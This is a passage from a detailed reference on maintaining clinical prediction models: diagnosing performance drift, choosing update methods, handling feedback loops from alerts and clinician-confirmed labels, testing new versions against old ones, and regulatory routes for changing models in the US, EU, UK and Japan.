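*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals create "AI-QI" units for this work, modelled on their existing quality-improvement teams. These units would distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter in any model's results, from special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the system. For special-cause variation, the team draws a cause-and-effect diagram that sorts possible causes of the fall in performance into three branches: changes in the inputs, changes in how common the outcome is, and changes in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. If a ward acts on the model's alerts, the diagram also needs a branch for changes that the alerts caused.

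| What the team finds | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing or has a new code | A fault in the data feed | Repair the feed |
| Recorded positive predictive value falls, but not after correction for treatment | Treatment prevents events | Leave the model alone |
| Recorded events rise, but blinded reviewers find no rise | Clinicians confirm false alerts | Correct the labels |
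| Blinded reviewers find more events at every level of risk | The condition has become more common | Recalibrate |
| Errors cluster around one input or condition | A new treatment, guideline or device | Refit or retrain |
| Errors begin with a new version | The update | Return to the previous version |

*A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the cause of a drop in performance matters. A sepsis model learns that doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and it performs worse after a new policy makes the test more common. If the policy requires the test after every alert, the model has helped to cause the change. Retraining would fit the new pattern only until the policy changes again, so it may be better to remove the test order from the inputs and keep the test result.

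A diagnosis also requires a record of how the model performed at the start. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals or clinics had put into use. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of them and tested 27% on outside data. If a model's calibration wasn't assessed during development, a team that later finds it poor may be unable to tell whether the problem is new.

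### Choosing the smallest sufficient change

Refitting here means estimating new weights for the model's existing inputs. Retraining from scratch also involves reconsidering the inputs and the type of model.

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Treatment or a repairable data fault explains the decline | A real decline continues if the diagnosis is wrong |
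| Change the threshold | The model ranks patients well, but staff get too many or too few alerts | The predicted risks stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are too high or too low across the board | It cannot repair a poor ranking |
| Refit | Some inputs now relate differently to the outcome | It needs more events and absorbs more label errors |
| Retrain from scratch | The task needs new inputs or a different type of model | It is the most sensitive to noise and discards earlier knowledge |
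| Withdraw the model | It causes harm or brings no benefit, and nobody has reliable labels to repair it | Patients lose any remaining benefit |

Recalibration can be as simple as multiplying every patient's odds by the same number. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the multiplier is 1.6, a 20% prediction becomes 29% and a 50% prediction becomes 62%. The patients' risk ranking stays the same, so the AUC does too. The alerts still change, because a fixed threshold of 25% now flags everyone whose old prediction was above 17%.

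Recalibrating a model on wrong labels is no safer than retraining it on them. In the invented ward, at an effective intervention rate of 25%, adjusting the model to the recorded events would lower the average prediction from 10% to 8%. It would also lower the predictions for patients below the threshold, even though those predictions were correct and the alerts never affected those patients.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* compares updating methods by their complexity, frequency and statistical guarantees. One-time recalibration, revision and refitting can all have strong guarantees. Methods that continuously recalibrate or revise a simple model have weaker guarantees, and other continuous methods may have none. All these guarantees assume that the new data represent the population the model is meant to serve. Exposed records don't meet this condition if the model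 is meant to predict what would happen without an alert. Even a valid guarantee may cover only average performance over several years, so the model could still harm a subgroup or perform badly for a month.

Medical data accumulate slowly, so simple updates often work well. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that no method was best across earlier comparisons, and that the choice depended on the amount of new data and the event rate. It adds that a new model can confuse people who know the old one.

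Otokiti and colleagues found that only 9% of 390 published studies of clinical models mentioned a plan or method for updating the model. The studies date from March 2020 to December 2021, and 98% of the models were still in research, so the figure is weak evidence of how hospitals now maintain the models they use.

### Scheduled, triggered and continuous updates

A developer can update a model on fixed dates, when a monitor detects drift, or continuously. Frequent updates can shorten the time that patients are exposed to a failing model, but they leave less time to check labels. A model that trains only on the newest data can also lose what it learned from older cases, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

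In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared scheduled and drift-triggered updates using the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network on records from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day. Their drift detector compares the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, which doesn't require patient outcomes, and triggers an update when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

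Drift-triggered updates performed better than updates at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating the model every 120 days using the previous 60 days of records, with a trigger at p < 0.01 and 1,000 patient encounters in each test. Training on longer periods led to forgetting and overfitting.

It is unclear how much triggered updating helps. Subasri and colleagues report that it raised the AUC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. The model's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across the diagnostic groups they list, so a gain of 0.44 would normally mean that the locked model had become worse than random. The figure may be a misprint, and it is useful only as evidence that performance improved, not of how much. The study's fixed schedules updated the model every 7 to 60 days, so it also does not show that a trigger is better than a fixed 120-day schedule.

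The data contained no feedback from this model because the team only simulated its deployment. They also end in August 2020, before St. Michael's, one of the seven hospitals, introduced CHARTwatch. Other tools and ordinary treatment may have affected the outcomes, but no update in the study learned from the effects of an earlier version's alerts. The results are therefore evidence about ordinary drift. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual learning.

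On a live ward, the model's own alerts could trigger its retraining. If nurses take more observations after an alert, the inputs and scores change, the detector flags the change, and the program retrains the model on records exposed to its alerts. A trigger should therefore start an investigation, and people should decide whether to update the model. Fixed review dates are still useful because labels copied from the model's output may not change the inputs at all, so the detector could miss them.

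Continuous learning removes the point at which someone could make that decision. An automated gate can partly remedy this by testing each proposed change before it takes effect. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes online hypothesis testing as the strongest method of this kind. The tests have to account for repeated attempts. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. The gate also needs independent labels, or changes that reproduce the clinicians' mistakes will pass.

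### Which records the new version may learn from

The Toronto result favours recent data, but a study of children and young people with type 1 diabetes favours the full history. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used about 11,300 weekly observations from 496 participants in four datasets. Their model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. They divided each dataset into six periods and compared four ways of updating:

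| Training data for each new version | Average AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| The latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| A random sample of all past data, the size of one period | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

The ranges cover the averages from four analyses, one each for sex, age, caregiver's education and family income. Arbitrariness measures how easily a patient's prediction changes when the team retrains the model on a different random sample of the same data, so lower is better.

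The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The Toronto team continued to train a neural network, which can lose what it learned from earlier data, during a pandemic that made older records less relevant. Bilionis and colleagues refitted a logistic regression from scratch each time, with far fewer patients. A hospital can replay its own past data to see which approach suits its model. If feedback is likely, the hospital has another reason to keep old data, because only the records from before launch are certain to be unaffected by the alerts.

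For the records collected since launch, there are four options:

- *Keep them* unchanged, which preserves the full range of patients along with every distorted label.
- *Mark them* with an input that shows whether an alert led to treatment.
- *Weight them*, so that untreated patients also represent similar patients who received treatment.
- *Drop them*, either all flagged patients or only those with suspect labels.

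The studies already described suggest that none of these options is safe by default. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, marking or dropping treated patients repaired only part of the damage and did little at high intervention rates. Adam and colleagues got good results from dropping every flagged patient, as long as they kept the clean original data. Weighting fails when nearly every high-risk patient gets treatment. Dropping records also makes the data less representative. Dropping every flagged stay removes most of the invented ward's events, while dropping only the flagged stays without an event, as the CHARTwatch team tried, leaves only true alerts among the flagged patients. The Toronto seven-hospital study suggests that selecting records can make an update worse when there is no feedback to remove. Updates that used all encounters did better than updates limited to correct predictions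 or to positive ones.

The choice should depend on which kind of label error is more common. If clinicians are confirming false alerts, blinded reviewers can correct the labels and the patients can stay in the data. Reviewing all 2,600 flagged stays would take about 1,300 hours at the earlier rate of two reviewers spending 15 minutes each per stay, so most hospitals would have to review a sample and weight it. If treatment is preventing events, reviewers can't determine what would have happened without it. The hospital then needs records from before launch, data from patients whose alerts it withheld, or a model of the treatment's effect. If it has none of these, it may be best not to retrain.

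### Whether retraining corrects itself

A recent theoretical result appears to support keeping all the exposed records. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that repeated retraining can find the right ranking even if the model strongly influences the outcomes. In the simplest version, the recorded event rate for a type of patient has two parts:

recorded rate = s + β × score

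Here s is the stable signal, the part that the model does not affect, and β is the strength of the feedback. On a ward where high scores prompt treatment, β is negative. Each retraining produces a new score:

new score = (s + β × old score) ÷ (1 + δ)

The developer chooses δ, a penalty that shrinks large predictions. If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the scores settle at s ÷ (1 + δ − β).

If β is the same for everyone, each final score is the same multiple of the patient's stable signal, so the model ranks patients correctly but gets their risks wrong. With β = −0.5 and no penalty, a patient with a 40% risk without extra care gets a final score of 27%, and one with a 30% risk gets 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the second patient gets no alert.

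The ranking can also fail if the feedback differs between patients, as Hardt acknowledges. In the earlier example, a ward treats sepsis well (say β = −0.6) and another condition poorly (β = −0.1). A septic patient's 40% risk then settles at 25%, while a 35% risk in a patient with the other condition settles at 32%, so the septic patient ranks lower.

Hardt also shows that three successive versions are enough to calculate β. In the earlier example where the share of prevented events equalled the score, the first three versions predicted 40%, 24% and 30.4%. The second change (+6.4 points) divided by the first (−16 points) gives β = −0.4. The risk without extra care is then 24% + 0.4 × 40%, which equals the correct 40%. On a real ward, the calculation would fail if the patients, the treatment or the staff's trust in the model changed between versions.

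The paper contains no clinical data. Its main results assume that each version fits its data perfectly and that outcomes respond to the score in a regular way. An alert that switches on at a threshold breaks the second assumption, so the proof does not cover the pattern of vital signs that stopped triggering alerts in every second version. The result gives some reason to expect rankings to survive retraining better than predicted risks do, but it does not justify skipping the release tests.

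### Comparing the new version with the old one

The first release test runs both versions on the reference set. The team should also run the original version, because small losses add up. If every update lowers the AUC by 1.5% and the test allows losses of up to 2%, every update will pass, but after five updates the AUC will have fallen from 0.88 to 0.82.

A bad update can look better than the current version if all the cases in the reference set come from the live ward. Patients with the earlier pattern of vital signs have a 30% risk without treatment, but blinded reviewers would find events in only 22.5% of them because treatment prevented the rest. A new version that predicts 22.5% would then seem better calibrated than the old one, which correctly predicts 30%. The set therefore needs some cases from before launch or from stays when alerts were withheld, and the team should report results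 for these cases separately.

The team should check calibration at several levels of risk, especially around the alert threshold, where a small error changes who gets an alert. They should also compare sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration in each subgroup that is large enough for reliable estimates. For smaller subgroups, reviewers can read the charts of patients whose predictions changed.

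An overall improvement can hide losses. In the invented ward, the old version catches 800 of 1,000 deteriorations. An update catches 60 that the old version missed, but misses 40 that it caught:

| | Update catches | Update misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version missed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The update raises sensitivity from 80% to 82% but misses 5% of the patients the old version caught. Staff who have learned to rely on the model for those patients may be slow to notice the misses.

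The ward could even prevent fewer events with the update. If staff can prevent half of the events among the 40 lost patients but only a quarter among the 60 new ones, the ward would prevent 20 fewer events in the first group and 15 more in the second, a net loss of five. If the lost patients mostly have conditions that the ward treats well, the team should suspect label inversion.

A small reference set contains too few deteriorations for such a comparison. Even with all 1,000 deteriorations, the difference between 60 gains and 40 losses is only borderline significant (p of about 0.05). A random sample of 587 stays would contain about 59 deteriorations, with three or four gains and two or three losses. The reference set therefore needs extra stays with deteriorations, which the team can weight when estimating rates for the whole ward.

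### Compatibility between versions

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure of how much of a model's correct behaviour an update preserves. The measure uses pairs of patients, one who had the event and one who did not. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who had the event the higher score.

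rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs that the old version ranks correctly

In one illustration with 30 pairs, the old version ranks 26 correctly and the update ranks 28 correctly, so the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. The update ranks only 25 of the original 26 correctly, so compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

The two AUCs set a minimum for compatibility when the update's AUC is at least as high as the old one:

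minimum = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

If the ward's AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.89, compatibility could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1, so the AUCs alone are little help in estimating how many correct rankings an update has lost.

Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on models that predict death among 8,577 intensive care patients. Ordinary updates had an average compatibility of 0.947. Adding a training penalty for lost rankings raised the average to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The AUC was 0.009 lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The study did not test whether clinicians notice or benefit from the improvement.

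The 5% loss in the ward example is a different measure, because it depends on the alert threshold and counts only patients with events. Ötles and colleagues suggest that threshold-based compatibility may suit alert systems better, while the rank-based measure suits tools that staff use to rank patients. A ward that uses alerts and a ranked list could report both measures.

Either measure is misleading if the labels come from clinicians' clicks. When clinicians confirm half of the ward's false alerts, 900 of the 1,700 recorded catches are false. A better version that stopped half of those false alerts would appear to lose 450 catches, or 26%. Compatibility should therefore be calculated on independently labelled cases.

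Any retraining can change some predictions. In the diabetes study, between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next, even though no clinician had acted on the model. A rate of 7% on the invented ward would change the prediction for 700 of 10,000 stays. Models with nearly equal performance also disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. A developer with several equally accurate candidates can therefore choose the one that misses the fewest cases that the previous version caught.

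Flips were more common among older participants, girls, and participants from families with lower incomes or less education. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of the lower-income group and 3.6% of the higher-income group. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 participants, so such gaps amount to very few people. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest period alone consistently widened differences between groups. Their averages support this for age but not for sex. The gap in sensitivity by age was 0.17 with the latest period alone, compared with 0.12 with all past data. The gap by sex was 0.13, compared with 0.16.

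### Shadow run, staged release and return

The remaining steps are a proposal, with example limits for the invented ward. The studies described here did not test them as a sequence. The developer may need a regulator's permission to make the change.

1. *Run the new version in shadow for four weeks.* About 770 stays will pass through the ward, enough to reveal missing inputs, failed runs and a large change in alert volume. They are too few to compare accuracy, since only about eight would involve a deterioration that one version catches and the other misses.

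2. *Release it to half of the beds.* The other half keeps the old version, so an outbreak or a staff shortage should affect both groups. To detect a false positive rate of 28% instead of 20%, blinded reviewers would need about 495 random stays from each half, which takes just over five weeks to collect. Detecting a rate of 25% would take about 13 weeks. Staff who work in both halves may carry habits from one to the other.

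3. *Set the stop rules before release.* Missing inputs or failed runs should stop the update at once. After full release, more than 65 alerts in a week, when the shadow run predicted 50, could pause it. If alert numbers vary only by chance, this limit has less than a 5% chance of causing a false stop in six weeks, and about a 95% chance of catching a rise in the false positive rate to 28%. A clear excess of false alerts in the blinded sample should return the ward to the old version.

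4. *Keep the old version running silently after release.* The team can then review every patient who deteriorates without an alert but whom the old version would have flagged.

5. *Practise the return.* Before release, the team should switch back to the old version on the working system and check that it gives the expected scores. It needs the old parameters, threshold, data-processing code and list of input codes. An old model may no longer work if the laboratory has since renamed a test.

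The shadow run is biased towards the new version because the old version's alerts are still live and staff treat the patients it flags. Over a year, staff would record all 60 deteriorations that only the new version flagged. At an effective intervention rate of 25%, they would record only 30 of the 40 that only the old version flagged, because treatment would prevent the other 10. The new version's net gain would appear to be 30 patients instead of 20. A new version that gained 40 patients and lost 40 would appear to have a net gain of 10.

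Switching back to the earlier version does not correct the data collected during the weeks the faulty version was in use. Those records still contain the false confirmations and prevented events it caused, and the next training run will use them unless someone has marked them. If each record includes the model's version number, the team can review or exclude the records from those weeks before retraining.

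## Getting regulatory permission for a model that changes

A developer who has tested an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A model that learns from its users does not meet that expectation because it keeps changing.

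Suppose the company that makes the invented ward's alert wants to retrain it every month on clinicians' confirmations and dismissals, and to send each new version to all its customers. The required filings vary by country, and the company's description of its training labels would partly determine whether anyone examines the feedback loop.

### When an update needs a new application in the United States

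Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer of a 510(k)-cleared device has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. For a PMA device, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement.

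Retraining that changes which patients get an alert would normally require a new 510(k) submission. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's responses, so a company that filed for every monthly version would have two or three more versions waiting by the time the first decision arrived.

In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA's detailed advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition recommends the same three-part plan but is now the current one, so a company filing today should check the details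 below against it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 edition also covers when a change still triggers a new application.

An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. If a company releases a significant change that departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. A company does not break any rule by deciding not to use its plan.

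### A plan for the ward alert

The middle column summarises the FDA's recommendations. The right-hand column is an invented example of what the ward alert's maker could propose.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Example for the ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific, testable changes, with their frequency, who or what releases them, and whether every site gets the same version | Refit the weights of the existing inputs each month to lower the false positive rate. Staff approve each release, and all hospitals get the same version |
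| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting and labelling data, retraining, testing against fixed limits, releasing and monitoring | Use clinicians' confirmations only to suggest training labels. Blinded reviewers label every test case. Sensitivity may be at most two percentage points below the original version's |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how testing controls the risks | False confirmations may become labels, prevented events may lower predicted risks, and errors may build up over 12 updates a year |

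The closest of the FDA's examples is hypothetical software that detects the onset of instability in intensive care patients. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the false alarm rate to improve significantly and sensitivity to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If an update meets both conditions, the maker can release it without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would have to file a new application to claim this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions of a future state.

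With monthly updates, it is important to measure the allowed loss in performance from the original device, because small losses can add up even if each version passes a comparison with the one before it. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. If an update fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the company should record the failure and not release the update.

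The company would also need more test data than one ward can supply. The invented ward has about 833 stays and 83 deteriorations a month, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points on sensitivity. Data from ten such wards would reduce this to about three. At the review rate used earlier, blinded review of every stay would take more than 400 hours a month for a single ward, so the company would have to review only a sample of stays or keep a standing test set.

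Reusing a standing test set can bias the results, and the FDA's example questions include how a manufacturer will prevent this. With 12 updates a year, the risk that at least one worthless update passes by chance grows, as it does with an automated gate.

### Whether the FDA would examine the loop

In an appendix to its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. This question is the closest the guidance comes to addressing feedback loops, which it does not mention by name.

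For copied labels, that is the right question. Suppose 900 of the invented ward's 9,000 patients without an event wrongly receive an event label. The effect depends on where those errors fall:

| | True value | All 900 errors are confirmed false alerts | The 900 errors fall at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 89% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 65% | 38% |

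Random errors in clinicians' labels make the model's sensitivity look much worse than it is, while errors copied from the model make every measure look better. If a reviewer asks about label errors, a candid company would have to say that its clinicians' errors are correlated with its model's, and the reviewer could then ask for independent labels.

If the company switched from blinded reviewers to clinicians' confirmations to judge alerts, an unchanged model could seem to meet the plan's goal of fewer false alerts. Judged by those confirmations, a better version that avoided half of the false alerts clinicians had confirmed would seem to miss events, as in the earlier compatibility example. The plan's limits would then block it.

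The FDA's other recommendations give partial protection. When clinicians' judgments define the reference standard, the agency asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and how the company settled disagreements. A nurse's click made with the alert on screen would be hard to defend as a reference standard. The company also can't switch to clicks later if its plan specified blinded reviewers. In the FDA's ventilator software example, a maker that had to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan needed a new application.

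The agency also recommends test data from several sites that did not supply training data. This helps show that a model works in other hospitals, but those hospitals may be using the same alert. Their records would then be as exposed to the alert's influence as the training records.

Events that treatment prevented are easier to overlook, because the patients' records are accurate. A reviewer might notice the problem when considering the FDA's question about keeping data relevant as clinical practice changes, but the guidance doesn't mention it directly, so the company should raise it in its impact assessment.

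If the FDA misses an error in its first review, it might not catch it when reviewing a later application, because it does not intend to re-review the adequacy of changes made under an authorised plan. It does ask for a summary of those changes and of the device's current performance. If the original plan allowed biased labels, every update that met the plan's limits would count as properly made.

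### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA calls changes that software makes automatically "continuous learning" and says it will consider plans that include them. It acknowledges that they add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go, and recommends discussing the plan with the agency before applying. For the ward alert, the company could cap the change in any patient's predicted risk or in the weekly number of alerts. Such limits would stop a sudden failure, but they would stop slow drift only if the company measured change from the original version.

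A plan may also allow different versions at different sites. The company has to say which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe the version each site has. The FDA's ventilator example includes site-specific retraining for patients with a particular condition, checked against patient outcomes and adverse events.

Local updates can also build local habits into the model. Under the earlier rule for resetting the alert threshold, a ward that confirms 10% of its false alerts ends up with a false positive rate of 22%, and a ward that confirms half ends up with 33%. If the company pools their records equally and sends both wards the same version, both settle at about 26%. The careful ward then gets more false alerts because staff at the other ward trusted the model too much. A plan for either local or shared updates should therefore include an audit of confirmations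 at each hospital.

The FDA recommends that labelling state that a device has a predetermined change control plan. Where appropriate, the labelling should also describe the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance. This information matters to a hospital that wants to mark its records with the model's version, and the hospital would have to process it 12 times a year if releases were monthly.

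### How many devices have a plan, and one that does

Few manufacturers use PCCPs. The 794 devices mentioned at the start of this reference had 43 plans, or 5%. Eglovitch reported that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, who did the count, called the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a consultancy's figure of 10.2% for new AI clearances by 2025. Both figures could be right if use rose over the period, but the second is less reliable.

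A buyer can check in the FDA's clearance database whether the agency authorised a predetermined change control plan for a product. The field for this reads "No" for one GE Healthcare imaging product cleared in January 2026, for example. It does not show what a plan allows. Nobody appears to have documented an authorised device that learns continuously from clinicians' responses.

MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, a GE HealthCare product with a plan, outlines organs on scans so that staff can plan radiotherapy. GE HealthCare (2026) announced its 510(k) clearance on 4 June. The new version adds a model for brain MRI scans and updates one for CT scans of the male pelvis. The company says the plan will help it extend the software to more parts of the body and more types of scan.

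This use of a plan is quite different from monthly retraining on confirmations. GE HealthCare says it developed the models on data from several institutions, and does not mention automatic updates or learning from customers' edits in its announcement. The company is probably using the plan to release a series of separately developed models faster. The changes it allows depend on the authorised text, because the FDA wants each change to be specific and generally within the device's existing indications for use.

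If a manufacturer did train on edited outlines, the loop would behave differently from the one on the ward. Suppose an outline is 8 mm out of place and clinicians move it halfway to the correct position. Retraining on their edits would halve the error each time. But if clinicians don't correct errors smaller than 3 mm, the model would stop improving once its error fell below that size, and its agreement with the "corrected" outlines would look perfect. A plan for such a product would need some outlines that experts had drawn without seeing the software's version.

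### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which seeks public comment on 26 questions by 19 October. It is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), and it is relevant only to software that meets the legal definition of a device (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). The ward alert, which produces a risk score, is not the document's main subject, but a language-model tool that summarises a patient's record and recommends treatment could be.

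Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible forms of monitoring after release:

- repeating the original tests against the original thresholds;
- having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs;
- watching for declining performance or drift.

Repeating the original tests is the most useful of these checks against feedback-loop drift, if the test cases come from outside the loop and are not used for training. The clinicians' review is prone to automation bias if they see the tool's answer before forming their own.

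The paper also raises a problem that a PCCP handles poorly. Many generative tools run on a model from another company, which may change it without the device maker's involvement. A hospital could then see a shift in clinicians' edits and wrongly attribute it to its own feedback loop. The National Law Review suggests that device makers require suppliers, by contract, to give timely notice of such changes.

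According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. One argument for this is that feedback loops appear only once clinicians use a device. When the FDA asked for views on monitoring AI devices in 2025, it noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical settings (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, 2025).

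But the exchange works only if manufacturers do the monitoring, and the record so far is poor. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Companies may hold unpublished monitoring data, but the FDA would still be relying on a kind of evidence that manufacturers have rarely made public.

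### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

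The company could argue that this wording does not cover the ward alert, because each version of the model stays fixed until the next monthly release and so does not "continue to learn". That argument would help it little, because Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs. This requirement also applies to batch retraining.

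The phrase "biased outputs" creates the other gap. It fits a false alert that a nurse confirms well, but not a correct alert that leads to successful treatment, even though that alert also produces a misleading label. A regulator could read the rule broadly enough to include the second case, but a company that follows the wording closely might check only for errors copied into the training data.

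The Act also has a counterpart to the American plan. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), however, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act does not prescribe the three-part format that the FDA recommends.

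Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use after release. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The requirement could apply when one vendor's kidney alert spoils the training data for another vendor's mortality model, although the two companies might not have access to each other's alerts.

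Medical device law also applies. The AI Act as adopted treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an assessment by an outside body, called a notified body. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs one, so the ward alert would almost certainly be high-risk. The company can combine the paperwork for both laws, but the Medical Device Regulation has its own requirements for substantial changes to a certified device, which Article 43(4) of the AI Act does not remove. The company should therefore agree with its notified body in advance that monthly updates within set limits need no further approval.

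None of the Act's high-risk duties binds device makers yet. For AI in regulated products, the duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028. Their scope may also change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's annex where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. A company planning a 2028 release should therefore check which part of the annex lists medical devices before relying on Article 15(4) or Article 43(4).

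### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for PCCPs with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023. The principles describe what a good plan looks like but do not authorise anyone to use one. A manufacturer still has to submit substantial changes to the approved body that certified its device. The rules may change. In October 2026, British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

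Japan has had a formal route, known as IDATEN, since 2020. Once the regulator confirms a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make each planned change after notifying the authorities, without seeking a new approval. The regulator prefers locked versions, which suggests that monthly batches would be easier to justify than continuous learning.

The table below roughly compares the four regimes for the ward alert's maker. The last column is a judgment about how each would probably work in practice.

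| | What the company files | Main evidence | Would the review reach the feedback loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An application with a PCCP, then internal records for each update | Fixed limits, separate test data and a justified reference standard | Copied labels probably, if the company describes them candidly; prevented events only if someone raises them |
| European Union | Technical documentation with the planned changes, assessed by a notified body | Device evidence now; under the AI Act, also an examination of bias and measures against feedback loops | Not by name under device law; explicitly once Article 15(4) applies |
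| United Kingdom | Substantial changes to the approved body | Evidence that the changed device stays safe and performs as claimed | Only if the reviewer or the company raises it |
| Japan | A change plan for confirmation, then a notification for each change | Evidence that planned updates stay within agreed limits | Only if the reviewer or the company raises it |

One set of evidence could serve all four: independently labelled test cases, some from before launch; results for both the original and latest versions; and an estimate of how often staff confirm false alerts. The American process is currently the clearest route to monthly updates. Assessors have the clearest reason to ask about the feedback loop under the European text.

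### Software outside device regulation

Some clinical software never goes through these reviews. US law excludes certain decision-support tools from the definition of a device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that displays a published guideline next to a patient's test results might qualify. A deterioration score that combines dozens of inputs would have difficulty meeting this condition, especially if a nurse has only minutes to act.

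Regulation leaves a larger gap for feedback-loop drift in models that hospitals build for their own patients. A PCCP exists only as part of a marketing application, so a hospital that files no application has no authorised limits on how it changes its model. It can retrain on last month's confirmations and install the result the same day. In the European Union, a hospital may make a device for its own use without a notified body if it meets conditions such as having a suitable quality system and justifying why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Because the AI Act ties high-risk status to outside assessment, such a model may also fall outside Article 15(4).

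In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed a new way to regulate models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants Congress to create a specific framework that would regulate these models without treating them as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, supported the plan.

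Feedback-loop drift is a good reason to regulate hospitals' own models separately from commercial ones. A hospital can see which alerts its staff dismissed, what treatment followed and which version was running, whereas an outside manufacturer may receive only the final labels. The hospital can also audit the charts and stop an update without waiting for a supplier. If each local model needed the same kind of regulatory application as a commercial product, some hospitals might keep using a failing version.

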